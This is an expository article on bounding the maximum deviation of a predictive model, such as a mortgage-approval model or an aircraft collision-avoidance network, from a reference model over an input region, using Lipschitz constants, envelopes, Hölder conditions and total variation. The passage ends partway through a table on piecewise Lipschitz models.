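# How a model's smoothness limits how far its output can deviate over an input region

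## The question: how far can a model's output stray over a set of inputs?

A predictive model is a function that takes a list of numbers and categories describing a case and returns a number. A mortgage-approval model, for example, takes an applicant's income, debts, property value and other features, and returns an estimated probability of approval. Before a lender uses the model, its analysts hold back some past applications, run the model on them and compare its outputs with the decisions loan officers made. The analysts accept the model if the two agree often enough.

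That test covers only the applicants in the held-back file. The next applicant may combine a very low income with an expensive house in a way that no past file contains, and the model will still return a number. How far that number could be from anything the lender would expect depends heavily on the model's smoothness, which is roughly how slowly its output changes as its input changes.

Aviation engineers have faced the same problem with ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its decision logic is stored in a lookup table of more than two gigabytes, which researchers trained small neural networks to replace. *Reluplex* (2017), which introduced an early method for proving properties of neural networks, pointed out that earlier certification had relied on 1.5 million simulated encounters, and that no finite number of simulations can prove that a network with continuous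 inputs is free of faults. According to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026), the European aviation regulator, EASA, takes a similar view of finite test sets.

Average accuracy can also hide where the faults lie. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) compares five of the networks with the certified table, entry by entry. The networks agreed with the table on 92 to 99 percent of the entries that call for no manoeuvre, but on only 57 to 70 percent of those that call for a turn. The no-manoeuvre entries fill a large and fairly uniform part of the table, so a single average would look reassuring.

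### The definition

Wei, Nair and colleagues (2022), in *On the Safety of Interpretable Machine Learning*, turned the lender's worry into an optimisation problem. They call its answer the maximum deviation:

maximum deviation = max over x in C of D( f(x), f₀(x) )

Here f is the model under assessment and f₀ is the reference model, which represents expected and safe behaviour. C is the input region (their term is "certification set"), the set of inputs over which the worst case is sought. D measures how far apart two outputs are. Suppose that a lender's old scoring rule gives some applicant a 0.30 chance of approval and the new model gives the same applicant 0.85. With the plain difference as D, the deviation at that applicant is 0.55, and the maximum deviation is the largest such figure over every applicant in C. (If a model's output jumps, it may come as close as one likes to a largest value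 without reaching it. "Maximum" then means the smallest number that no deviation exceeds.)

Wei and colleagues use D to compare scores rather than yes-or-no labels, because two labels can only be the same or different. For models with a single numerical output, they require that D be zero when the outputs agree and never shrink as one output moves further from the other. The absolute difference |f(x) − f₀(x)| meets both conditions. With that choice, the problem is to find where f − f₀ is furthest from zero.

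The scale for the scores still has to be chosen. A probability p can also be written as log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), and the two scales rank deviations differently. A move from 0.98 to 0.998 changes the probability by 0.018, and a move from 0.50 to 0.91 changes it by 0.41, but both change the log-odds by about 2.3. A lender who cares about the share of applicants wrongly approved will probably want probabilities, while an insurer who prices very rare events may want log-odds. Some models can also decline to answer and pass the case to a person. For these, Wei and colleagues suggest giving abstention a fixed, intermediate value of D, so that it counts for less than a gross error.

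### The reference model

The simplest reference is a constant, such as zero, the average prediction, or the model's output at one central input. With the last choice, the deviation is how far the output strays from its value at that input.

A second model makes a richer reference. It can be one that practitioners have used for decades and whose behavior they know, such as FICO, the best-known credit score in the United States, or CHADS₂, a point system for stroke risk. It can also be an earlier version of the same product. The US Food and Drug Administration lets the maker of an updated medical device show "substantial equivalence" to an approved one, and Wei and colleagues propose using a small maximum deviation from the approved model as evidence of that equivalence.

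Work with other aims makes the same comparison. *Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics* (2025) uses the known equations of a physical system as the reference and tries to prove that a neural network stays within a tolerance ε of them at every point of a region. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses a full neural network as the reference. The assessed model is a "circuit", a part of that network that is supposed to reproduce its behaviour. The method certifies that the two outputs differ by no more than a set tolerance throughout a neighbourhood of an input.

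Changing the reference therefore changes the maximum deviation and may also change which input attains it. A developer could pick a reference that shares the new model's faults, which would make the deviation small but meaningless. Wei and colleagues warn of this misuse and recommend transparent documentation to guard against it.

They treat a large deviation as a reason to investigate, not as proof of harm, since the new model may have picked up a real pattern that the old one missed. The input at which the maximum occurs is as useful for this as the maximum itself, because a loan officer can look at that applicant and judge which model is right. They also warn against using the maximum deviation as another score to minimise when choosing between models.

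### The input region and its distances

C should contain every input the model could receive. Wei and colleagues give the example of a body temperature of 27°C, which is severe hypothermia and very rare, but possible. C may also extend beyond the training data, as when developers have trained a model on men and want to know its worst behaviour on women.

For a table of features, the simplest region is a box. It sets a lowest and a highest value for each continuous feature and a list of allowed categories for each categorical feature, and it includes every combination of these values. A box is unrepresentative for images and other data with very many features, because most combinations of pixel values do not look like a picture of anything. A common alternative is to stay near real examples, which requires a way to measure distance.

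Take two applicants, and describe each by two features, debt-to-income ratio and loan-to-value ratio, on scales where one unit is one standard deviation. The applicants differ by 0.3 on the first and by 0.4 on the second. Three distances are in common use:

| Distance | Rule | Value here | Shape of a ball in two dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | add the differences | 0.7 | diamond |
| ℓ2 | straight-line distance | 0.5 | disc |
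| ℓ∞ | take the largest difference | 0.4 | square |

A ball of radius r around an input contains every input within distance r of it. In two dimensions, the ℓ1 ball is a diamond, the ℓ2 ball is a disc and the ℓ∞ ball is a square. With the same centre and radius, the diamond fits inside the disc and the disc fits inside the square. The same nesting holds in higher dimensions, so the maximum deviation over the ℓ∞ ball is at least as large as over the other two. The diameter of a region is the greatest distance between any two of its points, which is 2r for a ball in ordinary space.

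The gap between a box's ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ diameters grows quickly as features are added. A box with sides of length 1 has an ℓ∞ diameter of 1 for any number of features, but with 100 features its ℓ2 diameter is 10 and its ℓ1 diameter is 100. A limit on how much a model changes per unit of distance is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which distance it uses.

Wei and colleagues build their regions as unions of ℓ∞ balls of equal radius, one around each test example. At radius zero the region is the test set itself, and as the radius grows it fills the whole input space. On their mortgage data, the logistic regression and additive models had larger maximum deviations at every positive radius than on the test set alone, so checking only the test set would underestimate how far these models can deviate. The maximum deviations of the decision trees and random forests did not change with the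 radius.

Analysts usually encode a category as a row of zeros with a single one ("one-hot" encoding), so changing the category changes two entries by 1 each. No category can change until the ℓ∞ radius reaches 1, at which point the region grows abruptly because every category can change to any other, all at once.

### Likelihood and impossible inputs

The definition ignores how probable an input is, so a very rare kind of applicant counts as much as a common one. Wei and colleagues chose this deliberately, reasoning that harmful outputs often come from inputs nobody anticipated, and that a probability distribution estimated from past data is least reliable for those inputs. By contrast, *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) computes upper and lower bounds on the probability that a network gives an unsafe output. This suits an operator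 who can vouch for the distribution of inputs and tolerate a known rate of failure, but the guarantee no longer applies if the distribution shifts.

The worst case may be far more pessimistic than necessary. Some of the pessimism is intended because it comes from improbable inputs, but some is error because it comes from impossible ones. A box allows every combination of its features, including those that logic or arithmetic rules out. In census data with separate columns for sex and family relationship, a box contains female husbands, which are impossible if a husband is defined as male. Loan data has subtler cases. Debt-to-income ratio, income, interest rate and monthly instalment are related by a formula, so a search that varies each of them freely may return an applicant whose figures cannot all be true.

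Researchers who attack models with small input changes have met the same difficulty. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025), a literature review, sorts the constraints on such changes into three kinds: which features can change, what values each may take, and how features depend on one another. Of the studies it covers, 13 address all three. *FraudBench* (2026) describes a changed record that breaks such constraints as an invalid financial record, and so not a realistic attack. In *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026) check each altered record for categories with two active values or none, and give less weight in the final score to records that stray implausibly far from the original. Such checks are far from universal. *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (2026) lists as a limitation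 that its attacks do not fully encode which changes a borrower could really make.

Adding impossible inputs to C can raise the exact maximum but never lower it. A lender who computes the maximum over too large a box may get a number that is too high, but can still rely on it as an upper limit. Attack-based tests can err in the other direction. *TabularBench* (2024) found that ignoring domain constraints leads evaluators to overestimate robustness. Standard gradient-based attacks are bad at producing records that satisfy the constraints, and evaluators can easily mistake a failed attack for evidence that the model is robust.

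### Robustness verification as a special case

Most existing work on proving properties of neural networks addresses the narrower question of whether a model's decision stays the same throughout a small neighbourhood of one input. This is called robustness verification, and it fits the definition above with a constant as the reference.

Suppose the mortgage model outputs 0.70 for one applicant and the lender approves anyone above 0.50. Let f₀ be the constant 0.70, and let C be a ball of radius 0.1 around the applicant. If the maximum deviation over C is below 0.20, the lender approves every applicant in the ball. This condition is stricter than necessary, because a rise to 0.95 is a deviation of 0.25 but doesn't change the decision. A measure D that counts only decreases makes the condition no stricter than it needs to be.

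One difference between this special case and the general problem is the size of the region. Wei and colleagues observe that evaluations of robustness verification typically use radii of at most 0.1 on normalised features, whereas their own regions may cover the whole input space. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) has since considered larger regions, comparing two runs of the same network, on slightly different inputs, across a large box.

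The other difference is the second model. Finding the output ranges of f and f₀ separately and then subtracting them gives a valid limit, but often one too wide to be useful, because the highest output of one model and the lowest output of the other may occur at quite different inputs. *ReluDiff* (2020) gives an example with two small networks over a box of two features, where this method only limits the difference to between −25.76 and 22.93. *ReluDiff* instead tracks the difference itself through both networks together. Wei and colleagues left the two-model problem for neural networks to future work, but *ReluDiff* had already begun work on it, and *Revisiting Differential Verification* (2024) later returned to it. When a proof fails over the whole region, the 2024 method cuts the region in half and tries again on each half. For models built from many decision trees, *Versatile Verification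 of Tree Ensembles* (2020) had also shown how to maximise the difference between two models.

Christensen and colleagues compare the aircraft networks with the table at every point of a fine grid, and store the correct answer wherever the two disagree. An earlier study of the same system divided a slice of the input space into 304,000 boxes and used verification tools to cover every point inside each box. The grid check is simpler, but it doesn't cover inputs between grid points unless the system rounds each input to the grid or something limits how much the networks' scores can change from one grid point to the next. A mortgage lender with a file of tested applicants has the same problem, with a much coarser grid. Which properties of f and f₀ keep the maximum deviation small, and which make it possible to compute?

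## The Lipschitz constant and the bound it gives

The first property to consider is a limit on how fast the output can change. A function f has such a limit over a region C if some number L satisfies

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L · ‖x − y‖

for every pair of inputs x and y in C, where ‖x − y‖ is the distance between them. Mathematicians then call f "L-Lipschitz", after the nineteenth-century German mathematician Rudolf Lipschitz. The Lipschitz constant of f over C is the smallest L that works.

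The two applicants are 0.5 apart in ℓ2 distance. If the mortgage model gives one of them a 0.70 chance of approval and the other 0.60, its output changes by 0.2 per unit of distance between them, so L is at least 0.2. A lender can show that L is large by finding one steep pair like this, but a steeper pair may remain untested, so putting an upper limit on L requires knowing something about the model's formula.

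### The constant and the gradient

The gradient of a function at an input is the list of its slopes there, one for each feature. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, a review by Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), gives the standard result that a differentiable function's Lipschitz constant over a convex region equals the greatest length its gradient reaches there. A region is convex if it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points, as boxes and balls do.

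This is because, along the straight line from x to y, the output changes at a rate no greater than the length of the gradient at each point. The total change is therefore at most the greatest gradient length times the distance from x to y. No smaller constant works, because a short step in the steepest direction from the point where the gradient is longest changes the output at a rate almost exactly equal to that greatest length.

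How to measure the gradient's length depends on the distance used between inputs. With ℓ2 distance, it is the ordinary length. With ℓ∞ distance, it is the sum of the absolute slopes, because every feature can move by the full amount at once and the effects add up. With ℓ1 distance, it is the largest absolute slope, because the limit applies to the features' total movement, and the output changes most when all of that movement is in the steepest feature.

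Some functions have kinks where no gradient exists. For example, max(0, x), a common building block of neural networks, has a kink at zero and a Lipschitz constant of 1. Luo and colleagues handle kinks with a generalised gradient, built from the gradients at nearby points. If a function is already known to be Lipschitz, an analyst can leave the kinks out, because the gradients around them are enough to find the steepest slope.

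If the region isn't convex, the local Lipschitz constant may not hold across the whole region. Heinonen's *Lectures on Lipschitz Analysis* gives an example that cuts the plane along the negative half of the horizontal axis and halves the angle of every remaining point. This stretches no small neighbourhood, so the local constant is 1 everywhere. But two points one unit from the origin, one just above the cut and one just below, go from almost touching to almost two units apart. The local constant doesn't prevent this because the straight line between them crosses the cut, which isn't part of the region. Heinonen also shows that convexity can be relaxed: if any two points are joined by a path inside the region that is at most K times as long as the straight line between them, the constant over the region is at most K times the local one.

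This affects the unions of balls that Wei and colleagues use as regions, because two of the balls may not touch. A model could return 0.1 throughout one ball and 0.9 throughout the other, with a gradient of zero everywhere in both. To get a constant that also holds for two points in different balls, the analyst can find the largest gradient norm over a box that contains all the balls.

Categorical features raise a similar difficulty, since no value lies between "house" and "flat". If the model's formula accepts values between the zeros and ones that encode the categories, as in logistic regression, the analyst can treat the encoded features as continuous and use the gradient. Otherwise the analyst has to compute the difference in output between categories and divide it by the distance between their encodings.

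### From the constant to a bound

Let c be an input whose output is known, such as a typical applicant. Putting c in place of y in the definition gives, for every x within distance r of c,

|f(x) − f(c)| ≤ L · r.

If L is 0.2 and r is 1.5, the output stays within 0.3 of f(c). The same inequality limits the difference between the highest and lowest outputs to at most L times the diameter of C, because no two inputs in C are further apart than that diameter.

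For a ball, the second bound is 2·L·r, twice the first, because the output may rise on one side of the centre and fall on the other. A linear function does this and reaches both bounds.

Neither bound is very useful over a wide region. Over the 100-feature box with an ℓ2 diameter of 10, an L of 0.2 allows the output to vary by up to 2, but the mortgage model returns probabilities, which already can't vary by more than 1.

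### Two models

With the absolute difference as D, the maximum deviation is the largest value of |g|, where g(x) = f(x) − f₀(x) is the difference function. Applying the first bound to g gives

|g(x)| ≤ |g(c)| + Lip(g) · r,

where Lip(g) is the Lipschitz constant of g. Suppose that the new mortgage model returns 0.60 at c and the old one 0.55, that Lip(g) is 0.1, and that r is 1.5. The deviation is then at most 0.05 + 0.15 = 0.20 anywhere in the ball.

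An analyst may know only the constants of the two models, L_f and L₀. Between any two inputs, f changes by at most L_f times the distance and f₀ by at most L₀ times the distance. In the worst case they change in opposite directions, so

Lip(g) ≤ L_f + L₀.

Wei and colleagues' Proposition 3 states a weaker limit, giving g a constant of twice the larger of the two models' constants. Their proof first reaches the sum of the two models' limits, then replaces both constants with the larger one. If the models have constants 5 and 1, the sum is 6 and the proposition gives 10. The proposition is convenient in their setting because later formulas need only one constant, but an analyst who knows both should use the sum.

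Even the sum can be a loose bound. Let f(x) = 5x and f₀(x) = 4.9x. The sum of their constants is 9.9 and twice the larger is 10, but their difference is g(x) = 0.1x, so the true constant is 0.1. Over the interval from 0 to 1, with c = 0, the sum gives a bound of 9.9 on the deviation, while the actual maximum is 0.1.

The sum is so loose here because a Lipschitz constant records how steep a function is and not which way it slopes. The reference −4.9x has the same constant as 4.9x, and against that reference the difference function really is 9.9x. If the analyst knows only the two constants, Lip(g) could lie anywhere between |L_f − L₀| and L_f + L₀. (It can't be lower, because f is the sum of f₀ and g, which means L_f is at most L₀ + Lip(g).)

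This is a problem for what is probably developers' most common comparison, between a model and its previous version. Two versions trained on similar data will tend to have gradients that point in similar directions, which is when the sum is most pessimistic. A developer who has both formulas can get a tighter bound by subtracting one gradient from the other and then finding the greatest length of the difference.

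### A known value is needed

Now let f = f₀ + 100. An insurer's new pricing model might have this form if a programmer added the same $100 fee twice. The difference function is 100 everywhere, so it is perfectly smooth, with a Lipschitz constant of zero, but the maximum deviation is 100.

The Lipschitz constant therefore limits how much g can vary over the region, but not how large g is. Here the bound for two models gives 100 + 0·r = 100, which is exact, whereas leaving out the term |g(c)| would give a false bound of 0. The insurer can find the correct bound by comparing the two models only once, at c.

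Testing and smoothness guard against different faults. The first test case will reveal an error that affects every customer equally, however smooth the error is. Tests can miss a narrow spike between test cases, no matter how many cases there are, but a small Lipschitz constant rules out such a spike.

### Many known values

A lender has the outputs of both models for every applicant in the test file, so g is known at many inputs x₁, …, xₙ. Each known value gives its own upper limit on g(x), and all of these limits hold at once. If L is a valid constant for g, then

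g(x) ≤ U(x) = min over i of [ g(xᵢ) + L · ‖x − xᵢ‖ ].

Similarly, the lower limit is the maximum over i of g(xᵢ) − L · ‖x − xᵢ‖. The two limits are called the upper and lower envelopes. With one feature, the upper envelope is a zigzag line with low points at or near the known values and peaks between them.

Suppose that g is 0.02 at x = 0 and 0.06 at x = 1, and that L is 0.3. The first value alone would allow g to be as high as 0.32 at x = 1. With both values, the upper envelope peaks at 0.19, a little past the middle of the interval. This peak is the average of the two values plus half of L times the distance between the two points. The lower envelope falls no further than −0.11, so the maximum deviation over the interval is at most 0.19. If the lender then queries x = 0.5 and finds that g is 0.05, the bound drops to 0.13.

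How far apart are the envelopes at an arbitrary input? Sanjuan, Sánchez Pérez and Arnau (2026), in *Robust Pair–Restricted Lipschitz Regression with Global–Local Transfer*, give the answer: at most 2L times the distance to the nearest known input. It follows from using that nearest input in both limits. If every input in C lies within δ of a known one, it also follows that

maximum deviation ≤ (largest known |g|) + L · δ.

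A Lipschitz bound is one way to cover the inputs between grid points in the aircraft example. Suppose each of a network's scores has a Lipschitz constant of at most L, and every input lies within δ of a grid point. Each score then differs by at most L·δ between an input and that grid point, so the top score's lead over any other shrinks by at most 2L·δ. If the lead at a grid point is larger than 2L·δ, the network's decision is the same for every input within δ of that point.

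No formula can get a tighter limit from the same values and the same L, because the upper envelope U is itself a possible difference function. The construction of U comes from McShane's *Extension of range of functions* (1934).

First, U equals g at every known input. At such an input xⱼ, the limit from xⱼ itself is g(xⱼ). No other known input gives a lower limit, because g is L-Lipschitz and so g(xⱼ) ≤ g(xᵢ) + L · ‖xⱼ − xᵢ‖ for every i.

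Second, U is L-Lipschitz. Take any two inputs x and y, and let xᵢ be the known input that gives the lowest limit at y. Since ‖x − xᵢ‖ ≤ ‖y − xᵢ‖ + ‖x − y‖, the limit that xᵢ gives at x is at most U(y) + L · ‖x − y‖. U(x) is the lowest limit at x, so U(x) ≤ U(y) + L · ‖x − y‖. The same argument with x and y exchanged gives U(y) ≤ U(x) + L · ‖x − y‖, so |U(x) − U(y)| ≤ L · ‖x − y‖.

The lender therefore cannot distinguish g from U using what it knows, so any claim that g is lower than U at some input might be false. The same reasoning shows that no one can raise the lower envelope. Heinonen proves the result in the same way and notes that U is the largest L-Lipschitz function through the known values.

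The result uses only the known values and L. If the lender also knows that both models return probabilities, or that g is linear, the limit can be much tighter. A linear function of two features has only three unknown coefficients, so three well-placed queries determine it, but the envelopes would still leave a wide gap far from those queries. The tent-shaped function U may not resemble any model a developer would plausibly train.

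The envelope formula applies to a single output. For a model with m outputs, such as one score for each of m classes, an analyst can apply it to each output separately. Heinonen shows that the resulting joint extension has a Lipschitz constant of at most √m · L in ℓ2 distance. He also proves Kirszbraun's theorem, a harder result that guarantees the existence of a joint extension with constant L.

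Statisticians use the same envelopes to make predictions. *A Closed-Form Formula for Consistent Lipschitz Regression on Metric Spaces* (2026) takes the midpoint between them as its estimate. The midpoint is off by at most half the gap between the envelopes, and half the gap is at most L times the distance to the nearest known input. Sanjuan and colleagues apply envelopes to pig farms, using recent months of weather and production records to predict the share of sows that will farrow.

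In data of that kind, two months with nearly identical records may have quite different outcomes because of chance or measurement error, and a curve through both outcomes would need a very large L. Sanjuan and colleagues therefore let the fitted values depart from the recorded ones, with a penalty, to get a smaller constant. A lender who queries a deterministic model gets its exact output and can skip this step. If the model is randomised and the lender knows its average output at each queried input only to within ε, the upper limit rises by ε and the lower limit falls by ε.

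### The choice of distance

All of these bounds multiply a constant by a distance, and the product can depend heavily on how the analyst measures distance. For example, suppose a model has 100 features but returns only the value of the first. If each feature can move by up to 0.5 from its central value, the region is a box with sides of length 1, and the output can move by at most 0.5.

| Distance | Lipschitz constant | Distance from centre to corner | Bound on the movement |
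|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 1 | 50 | 50 |
| ℓ2 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| ℓ∞ | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The constant is 1 in every row because only one slope differs from zero, but the distance to a corner changes. With ℓ2, this distance is √(100 × 0.25) = 5, mostly due to features that have no effect on the output. A developer could truthfully report a Lipschitz constant of 1 in any of these distances, even though the resulting bounds differ by a factor of 100.

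The ℓ∞ bound is exact here because the region is an ℓ∞ ball, but it can be the worst choice on other regions. Suppose all 100 features have a weight of 0.1 and the region is an ℓ2 ball of radius 0.5. The ℓ2 constant is then 1 and the bound is 0.5, which is exact. The ℓ∞ constant is the sum of the weights, 10. Inputs in the ball can be 0.5 from the centre in ℓ∞ distance, so the ℓ∞ bound is 5. For a linear model over a ball, the bound is exact when it uses the distance that defines the ball.

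A Lipschitz constant for one distance can be converted to a constant for another, but the result may be larger than necessary. With d features, an ℓ2 distance is at most √d times the ℓ∞ distance, so a model with an ℓ2 constant of 1 has an ℓ∞ constant of at most √d, or 10 with 100 features. The ℓ∞ constant reaches √d when all the features matter equally. In the table's example, only one feature matters, so the true ℓ∞ constant is still 1.

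An analyst can also weight features differently in the distance. Sanjuan and colleagues multiply each squared difference by a weight, with weights that add up to 1. In the example with one active feature, putting all the weight on that feature makes the distance to any corner 0.5 and brings the bound back down to 0.5.

A Lipschitz model must ignore any feature with zero weight, however, because two inputs that differ only in such features are at distance zero and must therefore get the same output. Sanjuan and colleagues choose their weights by how well the resulting predictions perform, and build their predictor to meet this condition. A lender who used such weights with an existing mortgage model would first have to check that the model ignores the zero-weight features.

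### Local constants

A single Lipschitz constant for the whole region has to cover the part where the output changes fastest. Suppose the mortgage model's output changes by up to 0.8 per unit of distance in a narrow band around a debt-to-income cutoff, and by at most 0.05 per unit anywhere else. If the ball of radius 0.5 around an applicant lies wholly outside the band, the constant for the whole region gives a bound of 0.4 on how far the output can move from its value for that applicant. The local Lipschitz constant, taken over that ball only, gives a bound of 0.025.

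We can also combine local constants along a path. If the straight line between two applicants is one unit long and has 0.2 of its length inside the steep band, the output changes by at most 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.20, whereas the single constant would give a bound of 0.8.

An analyst can cut the region into pieces. For each piece, the analyst evaluates g at one point and adds the local constant of g times the piece's radius around that point. The largest of these sums is an upper bound on the maximum deviation. Smaller pieces give tighter bounds but require more evaluations and more local constants. The method also works for a function that jumps at the borders between pieces, as long as it is Lipschitz inside each one.

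Mathematicians also use "local" in a second sense. They call a function locally Lipschitz if every point has some neighbourhood on which some finite constant holds. For example, 1/x is locally Lipschitz on the interval (0, 1], although its slope grows without limit near 0. Saying that a model is locally Lipschitz, without giving a constant, therefore provides no bound over a region of any given size.

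### A second-order bound

If the slope itself changes slowly, an analyst can use that too. Suppose that the gradient of g is M-Lipschitz over a ball of radius r around c, which means that it changes by at most M per unit of distance. Then g stays close to the linear function that has the same value and gradient at c:

|g(x) − g(c) − ∇g(c) · (x − c)| ≤ M · r² / 2,

where ∇g(c) is the gradient of g at c. To derive this, walk from c to x. At distance t along the way, the slope in the direction of travel differs from its starting value by at most M·t. Adding up these differences from 0 to r gives M·r²/2. The deviation therefore satisfies

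|g(x)| ≤ |g(c)| + ‖∇g(c)‖ · r + M · r² / 2.

Within 0.5 of c = 1, the function g(x) = x², defined on the interval from 0 to 10, has a maximum of 1.5² = 2.25. The Lipschitz constant over the whole interval is 20, which gives an upper bound of 1 + 20 × 0.5 = 11. The local constant, over the interval from 0.5 to 1.5, is 3, which gives 1 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.5. For the second-order bound, the gradient at c and M are both 2, which gives 1 + 2 × 0.5 + ½ × 2 × 0.5² = 2.25, equal to the true maximum.

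The second-order bound also removes much of the looseness in the comparison of two models. It uses the gradient of g at c, which is the gradient of f minus that of f₀, so it accounts for the directions of the slopes. For f = 5x and f₀ = 4.9x, the gradient of g is 0.1 and M is zero, so the bound is exact. If the M of g is unknown, the analyst can use the sum of the two models' values of M. This sum may be too large because the models' curvatures may cancel, but the term containing M is small at small radii.

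At large radii, the r² term makes the bound looser than the ordinary L·r bound. Functions with kinks have no finite M, because the slope jumps at a kink. Many neural networks are built from max(0, x), so this method applies to them only when the ball contains no kink.

### Hölder order

Some functions are continuous but have no finite Lipschitz constant. The square root on the interval from 0 to 1 is one, because its slope grows without limit near zero. A more general condition covers such functions:

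|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ c · ‖x − y‖^β,

where c is now a constant and the exponent β is the order. Mathematicians call this a Hölder condition. Wei and colleagues call the function "c-Lipschitz continuous of order β", and order 1 is the ordinary Lipschitz condition. The square root meets it with c = 1 and β = ½.

The output then changes by at most c·r^β within distance r of an input with a known output. For the square root, a radius of 0.01 allows a change of 0.1. To halve that change, an analyst has to quarter the distance between queries, whereas halving the distance is enough for a Lipschitz function.

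Wei and colleagues allow any positive β, but on a convex piece a β above 1 forces the function to be constant. If we cut the straight line between x and y, of length s, into n equal steps, each step changes the output by at most c·(s/n)^β, so all n steps together change it by at most c·s^β·n^(1−β). When β is greater than 1, this bound shrinks towards zero as n grows, so f(x) and f(y) must be equal. For example, with c = 1, s = 1 and β = 2, ten steps limit the total change to 0.1 and a thousand steps limit it to 0.001. A leaf of a decision tree, where the output is constant, meets the condition for every positive β.

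If two models have different orders, Proposition 3 gives g the smaller of the two. This choice relies on Wei and colleagues' assumption that distances are normalised. Raising a distance between 0 and 1 to a smaller exponent gives a larger result, so the smaller order is valid for both models. Above 1, the larger exponent gives the larger result. For example, 4^½ is 2 and 4¹ is 4. An analyst who works with unscaled features must therefore rescale the distances, and adjust the constants to match, before using the proposition.

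### Functions applied in sequence

Many models compute a score f(x) and then pass it through a fixed function h. If f has Lipschitz constant L_f and h has Lipschitz constant L_h, then h(f(x)) has a Lipschitz constant of at most L_h · L_f, because f stretches any distance by a factor of at most L_f and h stretches the result by a factor of at most L_h.

Logistic regression, a standard example, computes log-odds s as a weighted sum of the features, then converts them into a probability p with the logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−s)). The function's slope is p(1 − p), which reaches its maximum of ¼ at p = ½. So if a mortgage model's log-odds change by at most 2 per unit of distance, its probability changes by at most 0.5 over the same distance. Luo and colleagues point out that an earlier paper gave the logistic function a Lipschitz constant of 1. That is a valid upper limit, but it makes every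 bound derived from it four times as large as necessary.

The product is exact only if the steep parts of the two functions coincide. If every applicant in the region has log-odds between 3 and 6, the logistic function stays away from its steepest point, and its local constant is about 0.045 instead of 0.25. Other models, such as one that predicts numbers of insurance claims, may end with the exponential function. Its slope at a score s is e^s, so it has a finite constant only if the scores have an upper limit.

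The rule also covers how D is chosen. Wei and colleagues observe that multiplying the difference by a positive number, or adding a constant to it, can change the Lipschitz constant of the result but not its order. They add that this is not guaranteed when D is a polynomial or an exponential. Their caveat holds for differences of unlimited size, but two probabilities never differ by more than 1. Over that range, squaring has a slope of at most 2, so the Lipschitz constant of the squared difference is at most twice that of g.

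Finally, the rule converts a limit on the difference in log-odds into a limit on the difference in probabilities, but the reverse works only if both probabilities stay at least a fixed distance from 0 and 1. For example, if two models' log-odds never differ by more than 2, their probabilities never differ by more than 0.5. The conversion from probabilities to log-odds has a slope of 1/(p(1 − p)), which grows without limit as p approaches 0 or 1.

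## Slope, range and jumps: three things "smooth" can mean

People who call a model smooth may mean that its output changes slowly, that it stays within a narrow range, or that it never jumps. The Lipschitz constant measures how slowly the output changes. A finite constant also rules out jumps, but a small constant is compatible with a wide range and a large one with a narrow range, as these functions of a single feature show:

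| Function | Interval | Lipschitz constant | Output range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01·sin(1000x) | 0 to 1 | 10 | 0.02 |
| 0.1x | 0 to 1000 | 0.1 | 100 |
| 0 below x = 0.5, and 1 from there on | 0 to 1 | none | 1 |

The sine wave's constant is 100 times the straight line's, but its range is 5,000 times smaller. The line has the larger range because it rises over a long interval, though gently. A ripple like the sine wave in a mortgage model's approval probability would move no applicant's probability by more than two percentage points. The step has no finite constant, because two inputs on either side of 0.5 can be arbitrarily close together and their outputs still differ by 1.

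An analyst who knows both L and some independent limit on the range should use whichever is tighter:

output range ≤ min( L × diameter, known range ).

For the sine wave, L times the diameter gives a bound of 10, so the known range of 0.02 is a much tighter bound. For the step, only the known range gives a bound. A model that returns probabilities has a known range of 1, and a decision tree's range is the gap between its highest and lowest leaf values. An insurer can also impose a range by capping premiums, and capping never makes a model steeper.

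Near a known input, the Lipschitz limit is usually tighter than the range. If the mortgage model returns 0.60 at c and L is 0.2, the Lipschitz upper limit reaches 1 at a distance of 2 from c. Beyond that distance, the range gives the tighter upper limit.

Wei and colleagues' mortgage experiments show that a model's smoothness can vary with little change in its range. Their additive models add up one function per feature, and each function of a continuous feature is a staircase with one step per "bin", or interval of values. Wei and colleagues treat the maximum number of bins as the setting that controls smoothness. The maximum deviation hardly changed when they varied this setting from 4 to 1,024. They suggest that extra bins make the staircases finer without widening the gap between their highest and lowest steps. In their logistic regressions, however, the maximum deviation rose with the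 sum of the absolute weights, which is the Lipschitz constant of the log-odds in ℓ∞ distance.

### Total variation

For a function of one feature, there is a measure of movement that counts slopes and jumps together. Choose any points in increasing order across the interval and add up the absolute changes in output from each point to the next. The total variation V is the smallest number that no such sum exceeds. If we choose only the points with the lowest and highest outputs, the sum is the range, so

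output range ≤ V.

This holds whether or not the function jumps. The step has a total variation of 1, equal to its range, and so does any function that rises from 0 to 1 without falling. If the function is Lipschitz on an interval of length s, V is at most L·s, so V gives a bound at least as tight as the Lipschitz one.

Suppose one curve in a pricing model changes by at most 0.01 per unit over an interval of 20 units, apart from a single jump of 0.3. Its total variation is at most 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5, and so is its range, even though the jump leaves it with no finite Lipschitz constant. Total variation is a poor bound on the range of a function that goes up and down many times. The sine wave completes about 159 waves between 0 and 1 and moves by a total of 0.04 in each, so its total variation is about 6.4, more than 300 times its range.

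The usual generalisation to several features adds up the length of the gradient over the whole region, but this total no longer limits the range. For example, a cone-shaped spike of height 1 and radius 0.01 on an otherwise flat plane has a slope of 100 over an area of about 0.0003, so the total is about 0.03. Narrowing the spike while keeping its height at 1 brings the total as close to zero as one likes. An analyst can still use the one-dimensional version along a straight line between two inputs.

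### Piecewise Lipschitz functions

Decision trees are among the most familiar interpretable models, but their output jumps at splits, so a theory that covered only Lipschitz functions would exclude them. Wei and colleagues therefore assume that if a model is interpretable, an analyst can easily divide the input region into a small number m of pieces, and that the function is c-Lipschitz of order β within each piece. The function may jump by any amount between pieces.

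| Model | Pieces | Constant c inside a piece |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | one per leaf | 0 |
| Rule list | one per rule, including the default | 0 |
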